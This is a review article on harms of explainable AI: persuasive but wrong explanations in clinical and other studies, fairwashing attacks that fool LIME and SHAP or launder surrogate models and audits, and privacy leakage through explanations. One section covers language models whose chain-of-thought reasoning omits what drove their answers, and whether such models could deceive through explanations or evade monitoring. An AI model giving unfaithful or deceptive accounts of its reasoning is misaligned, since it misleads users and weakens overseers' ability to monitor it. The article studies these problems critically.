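# Harms of explainable AI and their mitigation: misleading explanations, fairwashing and privacy leakage

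## False assurance from plausible explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. An explanation may mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced a diagnosis, or tell a refused borrower what income would have been enough. Such explanations can do harm even when the people who supply them are honest. A doctor may accept a wrong diagnosis because the explanation is convincing, or reject a correct one because the explanation seems muddled. Researchers on medical AI call this the white-box paradox, because explanations meant to open the "black box" of AI can make decisions worse. *Painting the black box white* (2022), a study of explanations in the reading of electrocardiograms, attributes the paradox to the fact that an explanation is itself an AI output and can be right or wrong like any other.

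Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) divide the paradox into two cases in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, their manifesto of 28 open problems in the field. In one, the advice is correct but the explanation is wrong, irrelevant or unclear, so the user rejects good advice. In the other, the advice is wrong but the explanation is persuasive enough that the user accepts it. This second case, which they consider "perhaps even worse", is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Both cases depend on the difference between a faithful explanation, which reflects what drives the output, and a plausible one, which people find convincing. Users can see how plausible an explanation is but mostly cannot tell how faithful it is.

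Researchers have done less work on correct advice paired with a bad explanation, which has effects beyond making people reject the advice. Cabitza and Natali (2024) gave people accurate advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations and found that the explanations swayed them, which they call an "XAI halo effect". *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice. Participants inferred flawed ways of reasoning from the explanations, and they understood how to do the task less well after the collaboration ended. Neither of the manifesto's cases covers this outcome, in which a person can accept a right answer and still learn a wrong method from it.

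### The argument for explanations, tested

The case for explanations as a safeguard assumes that an explanation shows the reasons behind an output, that people can judge whether those reasons are good, and that they will then catch outputs that rest on bad ones. Each assumption can fail while the others hold, and there is now experimental evidence on all three.

Many explanations in use may not expose a model's actual reasons, because a separate method produces them after training and only approximates what the model does. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues that comes close to the case where an explanation does expose a bad reason. The team randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states and showed them short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with predictions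 from a standard AI model and some with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point benefit from explanations had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have offset some of the biased model's harm, but not all of it. Even when the explanations showed evidence of the biased model's faulty reasoning, clinicians were less accurate than they were without AI.

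One possibility is that people do not look at the explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulation suite and had them prescribe fluids and a blood-pressure drug before and after seeing AI recommendations. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with a mean of 962 gaze fixations against 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The four explanations beside it drew about as many fixations in unsafe scenarios (94) as in safe ones (75), though the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. The physicians' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them, which is a reason to distrust studies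 that only ask users whether explanations help.

Testing the last step, catching errors, requires separating trials in which the AI was right from trials in which it was wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. GPT-5.1 produced the advice and the written explanations, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was correct exactly 75% of the time. Explanations raised the overall odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but the whole gain came from people agreeing more often with correct advice, and they were no better at spotting wrong advice.

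*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result, at least in one of its two settings. Factory workers at Siemens inspected images of electronic products for defects, and 113 American radiologists inspected chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone received a score from the AI, and half also received a heatmap marking the regions that influenced the score.

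| Experiment | Accepted correct advice, without → with explanation | Overruled wrong advice, without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, used-car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice in every row, but only the factory workers also became better at overruling wrong advice. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faultless and on defective products) rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, with no loss of speed, and 73.1% of those with heatmaps outperformed the AI working alone. The radiologists' balanced accuracy also rose, from 79.1% to 83.8%, because they raised fewer false alarms. They caught 90.4% of lesions both with and without heatmaps.

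The most likely reason for the difference is that a factory worker can check the explanation. The heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board, and the worker can compare it with an image of a faultless board to see whether the component is missing. There is no such reference for a shadow on a lung. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work finding that whether people can verify a claim for themselves predicts their reliance better than whether the system explains itself. However, this remains an interpretation, because the factory result comes from one shift at one plant and nobody has varied how easy the explanation is to check within these two tasks.

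Average accuracy can rise even when explanations make people less likely to overrule wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task, let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the rate at which people accept correct advice and *r* the rate at which they overrule wrong advice. The share of correct decisions is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised *a* by 4.7 percentage points and lowered *r* by 2.3, though chance could explain the drop in *r*. With *p* at 0.75, these changes raise average accuracy by about 3 points. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate AI, the gain would be smaller, and it would disappear if the AI were right only about a third of the time.

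The same experiment tested another form of transparency, which showed separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. This raised *a* by 4.9 points and lowered *r* by 6.1, so it would break even with an AI that is right about 55% of the time. People would probably trust such a poor adviser less, and the thresholds are only illustrative. Still, an explanation that makes people agree more will look helpful in any study with a good enough AI. In this experiment, accepting every piece of advice would have made participants right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the best-performing group.

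Bansal and colleagues (2020) raised this problem early, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Most previous studies had found that explanations help, but typically with AI systems much more accurate than their users. When Bansal and colleagues set up tasks in which people had something to contribute, human-AI teams outperformed both people and AI alone, but explanations helped no more than displaying the AI's confidence. Some favourable results come from even narrower tests. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so it could not detect over-reliance.

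Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. People performed better with support from an explainable AI than with no support, but adding explanations to AI advice produced only a small further gain across 7,706 participants. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

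Explanations mostly help people accept what the AI recommends, so they are more useful the more often the AI is right. These averages don't support the claim that explanations generally harm decisions or that they protect against a bad model.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write a fluent justification for any verdict, true or false, whereas a heatmap is at least computed from the model it describes. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how such justifications affect belief. They had GPT-3 complete the phrases "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for news headlines, then selected coherent results until they had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5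 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their rating. The full sample of 1,192 people includes a group that rated trivia. The results for news headlines come from the 589 people on whom Danry and colleagues (2025) focus in the conference version.

A false verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, a little under half the effect of the verdict alone. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. A higher score on a test of reflective thinking gave no detectable protection. People who reported knowing more about a topic were, if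 anything, slightly more inclined to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation.

People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the conclusion did not follow from the explanation. This is only slightly reassuring, since better models can be expected to make fewer such errors. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that misleading explanations sustained users' trust in incorrect outputs, most effectively when they resembled expert communication, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and readable prose. For mathematical and logical problems, a formal derivation was about as effective as cited authority.

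The researchers in Danry's experiment asked for the deception, but others have tested whether models describe their own reasoning accurately when nobody asks them to mislead. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the usual test, researchers slip a hint towards one answer into the prompt and, when the hint changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts how Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models would take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then rationalise it in their chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain short or inserted errors into it and found that the model could still arrive at the correct answer, which means that something besides the written steps contributed to the answer in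 those cases.

Models trained specifically to reason give more faithful explanations, though not perfectly faithful ones. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, found that their explanations were not always faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another comparison, in which QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without such training. That comparison used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion, on one set of exam questions, and newer models have since superseded all three. Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with a different argument each time.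 Reasoning models did better on this test too, but were still not entirely faithful.

Reasoning models often produce a long internal draft before a shorter visible answer. *Lie to Me* cites work by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that the drafts may be more faithful than the visible answers, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If this pattern holds, users see the less reliable of the two explanations.

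This evidence bears only partly on another worry in the manifesto, that highly capable agents may learn to deceive people deliberately through their explanations. Deception in that sense requires an explanation that differs from the real cause of the output, a false belief that results from it, and a system that gives the explanation *because* it will produce that belief. The hint tests establish that explanations can differ from the real cause. Danry's experiment establishes that false explanations produce false beliefs, but in that experiment it was the researchers who intended to mislead. Neither design tests whether a model omits something in order to mislead. A chain of thought may leave out a hint simply because training never rewarded mentioning it.

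Unfaithfulness still matters to the worry because it weakens a tool people might use to detect deception, though opinions differ on how much. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative despite being unfaithful in this sense. Other work, described in *Lie to Me*, found that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors.

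### Remedies aimed at the user

Longo and colleagues suggest withholding explanations where they do harm, and name radiology as a possible case. The radiologists' results in the table above give a rough estimate of the effect. Those without heatmaps overruled 57.7% of wrong predictions, compared with 50.8% for those with heatmaps. But they also accepted far fewer correct predictions, and their balanced accuracy was 4.7 points lower, so withholding all explanations would have done more harm than good. Withholding only the misleading ones would require a system that can detect when its advice is wrong, and such a system could flag or withdraw the advice itself. The results of Bansal and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, showing the AI's confidence instead of its reasons.

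A more ambitious proposal is to show explanations that disagree. The manifesto calls these "perorative", after the closing speech in a trial. The system presents arguments for several possible conclusions, including contradictory ones, and the human decides as a judge would. Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" is similar: the system offers evidence for and against each option and makes no recommendation. The used-car experiment came close to testing this approach. On half the listings, the verdict based on the photographs contradicted the verdict based on the specifications, and one group of participants saw both verdicts, each with its own explanation. Seeing the verdicts conflict did not change people's decisions, but seeing them agree did. People took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

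This differs somewhat from what the manifesto and Miller propose, because participants also saw an overall recommendation and could fall back on it. The result does suggest that opposing arguments have little effect when shown alongside a recommendation. Mishra and colleagues review related studies, which had mixed results. A dissenting second opinion made people rely less on the AI whether or not it was correct, so they followed less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice. A system that asked people for their opinions on separate aspects of a decision and discussed the conflicts with them led to more appropriate reliance than conventional explanations did. Danry and colleagues report that people were better at recognising logically flawed statements when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when an always-correct AI explained the answer. They add that a deceptive system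 could use the same technique.

"Cognitive forcing" methods interrupt quick agreement, and the best known makes people decide before they see the advice. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that an independent first judgment can reduce over-reliance, and Mishra and colleagues note that it takes more effort from the user. Deciding first is not enough on its own, however, because every participant in Danry's experiment committed to a rating before seeing the AI's verdict, and deceptive explanations still swayed them. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, compared advice shown during the task with advice shown at another point and concluded that no single arrangement suits every use.

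Telling people how their decisions turned out may matter more than any of these. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing each human-AI team with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. When people received explanations but never learned the correct answers, teams did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people received both explanations and feedback, teams did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

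That pattern makes sense if people need to see explanations succeed and fail before they can tell good ones from bad. But the evidence for it comes from comparisons between studies. Only 24 of the 370 measured effects combined explanations with feedback, and none of the 74 studies randomised feedback. How soon people can get feedback also depends on their work. Factory inspectors can learn within hours whether a rejected circuit board was faulty, while a radiologist may wait months to find out what a shadow on a lung was, or may never find out.

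## Manipulated explanations and fairwashing

Explanations can mislead people unintentionally, but companies can also use them to mislead people on purpose. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice, which means promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. A company can build a model that makes an unaltered explanation method give the wrong answer. It can also present a simpler, fairer model as the explanation of the real one, or choose the most convenient of several true explanations.

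### Models that fool the explanation method

LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods for scoring how much each feature contributed to a decision, alter a person's record many times and measure how the model's output changes. LIME adds random noise to the features, while SHAP replaces some of them with typical values from the data. Many of the resulting records look artificial, such as one showing a defendant with 2.3 previous convictions.

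Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They combined a biased rule *f*, a harmless rule *ψ* and a detector that guesses whether a record is real. The combined model *e* works as follows:

*e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) if *x* looks like a real record, and *ψ*(*x*) otherwise.

Real people therefore get the biased decision, but the explanation method mostly receives outputs from the harmless rule. The researchers trained the detector, a standard classifier, to distinguish real records from copies altered in the way LIME or SHAP would alter them.

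One test used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased rule labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, while the harmless rule used an invented "decoy" feature unrelated to race. For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to 0.0 and its weight for the decoy from 0.0 to 0.42. The table shows how often the sensitive feature no longer ranked first after the attack when the harmless rule used a single decoy.

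| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | SHAP attack's agreement with the biased rule on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (race) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (gender) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME gave the same output as the biased rule on every real record. When the target was SHAP, the detector made more mistakes. In Communities and Crime, it must have sent at least a quarter of the real records to the harmless rule, so the model discriminated less than its owner wanted. With two decoys, the attack hid race from SHAP in only 67% of cases in COMPAS and 71% in Communities and Crime. Attacks built for LIME also failed against SHAP, so a company has to know which method the auditor will use.

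One defence is to make the artificial records more realistic. When Slack and colleagues weakened the detector until it could no longer tell real records from altered ones, both methods ranked race first again. This defence needs only the ability to query the model, but working out what realistic records look like is a hard statistical problem.

Another defence avoids artificial records. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations with a metric called AXE. AXE takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the real records most similar to the explained record on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's decisions on these neighbours predict its decision on the explained record. In ten versions of Slack's attack, explanations that named the true feature always scored higher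 than those that named a decoy. In one COMPAS test the scores were 0.992 and 0.739. Two older metrics that rely on altered records failed half of their tests.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to produce explanations. Its method fits one simple model to recorded inputs and decisions, hiding random features during training. Each feature's score reflects how much knowing its value should change one's prediction of the decision. In each of ten attacks, the method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases, and in six of them it did so in every case. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5% of cases in all but one attack.

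Both tools need only a log of real records and decisions. That may be all a regulator gets, because the Rule of Thumb paper interprets Article 74 of the EU's AI Act as letting regulators see outputs on existing data but not always query the model with new data. But the attacked models decided on race or gender alone, which is the easiest case. If a lender decides by postcode, and postcode is closely correlated with race, both features will predict its decisions and neither tool can reliably identify which one the model uses. Both tools also depend on the log being genuine.

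### Fairer surrogates presented as explanations

A company can leave its model unchanged and explain it with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates its decisions. Many surrogates can imitate a model about equally well while following different rules, so a company that wants to deceive people can search for the one that suits it. The news organisation The Markup had no access to Amazon's product-ranking system, so it trained an imitation to audit it. *Rule of Thumb* repeated the audit and found that a second imitation was equally accurate, at 69%, but that SHAP ranked its most important features differently. Neither imitation was intended to deceive.

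LaundryML, the algorithm that Aïvodji and colleagues built to demonstrate the danger, runs that search. It looks for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · length.

Error is the share of people for whom the rules and the model disagree. Unfairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Length is the number of rules. Raising β makes the search favour surrogates that look fair, and raising λ makes it favour short ones.

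Suppose a lender's model approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, a gap of 0.20 in approval rates. A surrogate model copies these decisions, except that it refuses four of the approved men and approves four of the refused women. It approves 26 men and 24 women, which reduces the gap to 0.04. The surrogate still agrees with the lender's model on 92 of the 100 people, and this agreement rate, called fidelity, makes it look like a good explanation.

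Hiding a gap between two groups lowers fidelity less when one group is small. A company can hide the gap by changing the surrogate's decisions only in the smaller group, which lowers fidelity by the gap multiplied by that group's share of the population. For a group making up 10% of applicants, hiding a gap of 0.20 lowers fidelity by two percentage points. Real surrogates usually lose more, because a short list of rules can't pick out exactly the decisions that need to change.

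On census income data, LaundryML found a surrogate with 90.8% fidelity that cut the gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. On reoffending data, its surrogate cut the gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.080, but with only 74.8% fidelity, so the explanation would contradict the actual decision for about one person in four.

The algorithm can avoid such contradictions by generating a separate explanation for each person. The researchers tested this on 2,634 women who received an unfavourable income prediction and whose closest matches in the data showed a gap of more than 0.05. With β set to 0.9, LaundryML found rules for each woman that matched her prediction and showed no gap among her closest matches.

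In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested the attack more widely, using logistic regression, a simple statistical model, as the surrogate. They required the surrogate to show less than half the unfairness of the model it explained, but its fidelity stayed above 92% on the census data, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card defaults. The result held for several kinds of model and four measures of fairness.

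Such surrogates usually did about as well on people they had not been fitted to, so an auditor might not expose one by testing it on new people. Many also worked for other models. In one case, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models trained on the same data. A company could therefore update its model and keep the misleading explanation.

Since high fidelity proves little, Aïvodji and colleagues suggest calculating how fair a surrogate could look at a given level of fidelity. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence that the model is fair. Shamsabadi and colleagues proposed another check in 2022. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes it as comparing the surrogate's fidelity across groups. Large differences suggest fairwashing,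 although any imperfect surrogate will show some difference. In the lending example, fidelity is 92% for both men and women, so the auditor would also have to notice that all the errors about men are refusals and all the errors about women are approvals.

Anyone who can make these checks has the model's decisions and knows which group each person belongs to, so they can compare approval rates directly. The lender approves 60% of men and 40% of women, whatever the surrogate shows. Comparing rates also exposes Slack's models, because they still discriminate against real people. Misleading surrogates are therefore most dangerous to people who can't make this comparison, such as an applicant who sees only one decision.

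### Choosing among true explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision. There are often several such explanations, and a company needs to show only one. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but it would also have accepted her if she had identified as male. The lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by its own standard it should have given her the second explanation.

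Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the company's procedure could have produced one that ranks higher. The procedure consists of the company's models, its methods for generating counterfactuals and its rule for ranking them. However, a company can look at the possible explanations before it announces a ranking rule. For example, a lender might reject a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have accepted her if she were male and earned €3,000 more, or if she earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and were a year older. A rule that prefers fewer changes favours the first explanation, while an equally standard rule that prefers a smaller overall distance favours the second.

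What an auditor can detect depends on access:

- **Full access to the stated procedure.** The auditor can rerun everything, including the random choices. The researchers simulated a company that secretly avoided explanations mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. When its stated rule was distance, checking ten people exposed it. When its stated rule was the number of changes, ten people revealed nothing, and checking 100 turned up eight suspicious cases.
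- **Partial access.** Without the settings that fix the random choices, ordinary variation can hide the manipulation. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs on the same 500 people, with one run in each pair barred from changing sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so it looked better than the honest one.
- **Explanations only.** Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if the auditor can assume nothing about the models, methods or ranking rule. An auditor may still catch a company that claims to use a simple model. A linear model, for example, cannot reward a high income for women and penalise it for men.

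Even full access doesn't show which other runs the company tried and discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend setting the procedure in advance, ideally through common standards for each industry. If auditors can query the model, they can also test it more directly by changing only the gender on Alice's application and checking whether the decision changes. This would reveal direct use of gender but not the use of a proxy for it, and a detector like Slack's might recognise the altered application.

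### Manipulating the audit itself

Counting decisions works only if the auditor sees the decisions that real people get. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a platform that gives its users one set of answers and the auditor another. To detect this, the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers look like, perhaps from a public dataset. The researchers prove that such knowledge gives no protection if the platform knows what the auditor expects, because the platform can return answers that are both fair and plausible to the auditor, as long as such answers exist. They note that the detector of Shamsabadi and colleagues has the same weakness, because the auditor's expectations come from the platform's own answers.

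One proposal is for auditors to keep a secret set of records whose correct answers they know. A platform that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of them wrong, and too many errors will reveal the manipulation. In experiments, platforms could hide gaps between groups of 10 to 20 percentage points if nobody checked for errors. With the check, the gap they could hide when recognising smiles in photographs fell to zero as the number of queries grew. For another photo task and for two models predicting employment, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 queries. Models are consistently accurate at recognising smiles, so extra errors stand out, whereas on harder tasks the auditor has to tolerate more of them. The check also fails if the correct answers show no gap between groups, because making the platform's answers fairer then makes them more accurate.

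Some audits let the company supply the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could choose a sample that looks both fair and representative. It focuses on the ratio between two groups' approval rates, which several rules require to be at least 0.8. In the lending example the ratio is 0.67, so the lender would need a sample with more approved women or fewer approved men. A regulator with the full dataset can test whether the sample matches it, but small distortions can pass these tests. Companies often resist sharing the full dataset, citing confidentiality.

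A company can also pass an honest audit and then replace the model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this could do if the new model must agree with the old one on everyone the auditor checked. They prove that the gap can grow by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*,

where *B* is the number of people checked and *s* is the size of the larger group. *N* is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. If *B* exceeds *N*, the bound is zero.

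In the lending example, *N* is 40: the 20 refused men and the 20 approved women. Even if the auditor checks the 20 most useful people, the gap can still grow by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60. If the sample must contain equal numbers of men and women and reproduce the original gap exactly, the gap can grow by at least 0.56.

These are worst cases because they assume the company can change its model's decision about any one person without affecting the others. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regression on COMPAS, checking about 50 people left it little room for manipulation. They suggest that repeated audits and monitoring after deployment could reduce this room further, but they did not test either.

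### Cases in deployed systems

None of these papers reports a company caught manipulating the explanations of a deployed model. Researchers devised the attacks and mostly ran them on public datasets. The closest cases that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite both involve Meta, though neither involved explanations. One concerned inconsistencies in data that the company had shared with scientists, and the other differences in the behaviour of Facebook's recommendation algorithm before and during a study of political polarisation.

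Lafargue and colleagues point to an example from outside AI, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected test conditions and temporarily reduced their emissions. Slack's detector works on the same principle. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that companies don't do this, because outsiders rarely have the access needed to catch them.

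## How explanations leak models and personal data

Even an honest and faithful explanation can do harm, because it contains information that the decision alone does not. Suppose a lender explains its refusals. A competitor could use the explanations to copy the lender's model (model extraction). Someone else could work out whether a particular person's record was in the model's training data (membership inference). And anyone who gets hold of an applicant's explanation might reconstruct the applicant's income and debts from it. Model extraction harms the lender, membership inference harms people in the training data, and reconstruction harms the applicant, who may never have been in that data.

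Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 25 studies of such attacks. They argue that the right measure of the danger is marginal leakage, which is how much better an attack does with the explanation than the same attack does without it:

marginal leakage = *M*(predictions and explanations) − *M*(predictions only)

Here *M* is any measure of the attack's success, and the attacker's background knowledge and number of queries stay the same. The comparison matters because predictions leak information too. Many studies add explanations and improve the attack method at the same time, so their results don't show how much the explanations contributed.

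### Copying the model

The simplest case is a lender that computes a score *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *x* lists the applicant's features, *w* lists their weights and *b* is a constant. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For this model, those rates are the weights *w* for every applicant. An attacker can therefore read every weight from one explanation and calculate *b* from the same applicant's score. With scores alone, the attacker would need one query per feature, plus one more.

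*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to a simple kind of neural network with one hidden layer. The network divides the possible inputs into regions and behaves like a linear model within each, so its gradient changes only at the borders. An attacker can search along a line for the points where the gradient jumps and use each jump to recover the weights of one hidden unit, except for their sign. The attacker then needs a few predictions to determine the signs. Under some conditions on the weights, copying a network with *h* hidden units takes roughly *h* log *h* queries, however many features the inputs have. With predictions alone, the number of queries also grows with the number of features.

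Researchers copied image classifiers using the same training procedure with and without gradients, so the comparison fairly measures how much extra information the gradients leak. For a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. The advantage was smaller for two larger, more complex networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference.

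Counterfactual explanations leak a model's decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. If a lender refuses an applicant who earns €27,000, an attacker learns one point on the refusal side. If the lender adds that it would have approved the applicant at €30,000, the attacker learns a second point, on the approval side. If €30,000 is also the lowest income the lender would have approved, the attacker knows exactly where the boundary lies for people otherwise like this applicant. For a linear model, the shortest straight path to approval meets the boundary at a right angle, so one exact counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary. For other models, an attacker can collect many such pairs and train a surrogate model on them.

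Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested this attack on the Adult census data, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related. After 1,000 queries, the attacker's copy of the model had about 93% fidelity. An attacker who knew nothing about the distribution reached 84% to 86%. A copy trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals reached only 81%.

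That last figure probably makes counterfactuals look more dangerous than they are. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and the copy trained on predictions was also 76% accurate, so it may have learned little more than to give the most common answer. The results on COMPAS, the reoffending data, are more informative. The best copy trained on predictions alone had 85% fidelity after 1,192 queries, while a copy trained with counterfactuals reached about 92% after 500. Each of those 500 queries gave the attacker two labelled records instead of one, but the total of 1,000 records was still below 1,192, so the counterfactuals helped more than the same number of ordinary predictions would have.

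Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack by Khouna and colleagues that uses counterfactuals to make exact copies of decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees. They also single out an experiment by Yan and colleagues as a relatively clean measure of how much more a model leaks when it gives explanations. In it, adding explanations raised the accuracy of copied image classifiers by at most 1.5 percentage points on two easy datasets, but by up to 9.3 and 7.5 points on two harder ones.

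### Identifying training records

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with diabetes, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the data also learns the diagnosis.

Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a model is usually more certain about them than about new ones. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, looked for signs of this in gradient explanations. Close to the boundary, a small change in a feature can alter the decision, so the features' scores are large and uneven. Further away, they are small. For an explanation with scores *φ*₁ to *φ*ₙ and mean *φ̄*, the researchers calculated

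Var(*φ*) = Σ (*φ*ᵢ − *φ̄*)²

and guessed that a record was in the training data if this value fell below a threshold.

The attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital records, where the models were heavily overfitted. The shopping model was 100% accurate on its training data but 75% accurate on new data, and the hospital model's accuracy fell from 98% to 52%. The attack did no better than guessing on the Adult data and on records of diabetic patients, where the models were about as accurate on new data as on training data. It also failed on photographs, even though those models were overfitted, because the variance differs so much from one image to the next.

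Even where the attack worked, adding the explanation leaked little extra information. When Shokri and colleagues gave an attacker the explanation together with the model's prediction or its error on the record, the attacker did no better than with the most useful of these alone. Gradient explanations would therefore add most to the privacy risk when a service hides the model's confidence and returns only a decision and an explanation.

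Explanations that cite influential training records are much more dangerous, because they reveal the data directly. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker could use them to recover almost an entire training set when the records had many features. Records from minorities were especially exposed, because unusual records tend to have more influence on a model.

Counterfactuals can also reveal whether a record was in the training set. If training pushes the decision boundary away from training records, those records should be further from their counterfactuals. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) presents an attack that uses this distance and needs only one counterfactual per record. The stronger version trains other models on similar data to learn what distances are normal for records outside the training set.

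The researchers tested the attack on three datasets with three ways of generating counterfactuals. Its best result was on home-equity loan data, where it found 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. On the Adult and diabetes data, the same version of the attack found between 0.95% and 1.59%, close to the 1% that random guessing would find. In the best result, the training records were unusually close to their counterfactuals, the opposite of the expected pattern. The researchers suggest that the generator, which had learned to produce realistic records, tended to produce ones resembling its training data.

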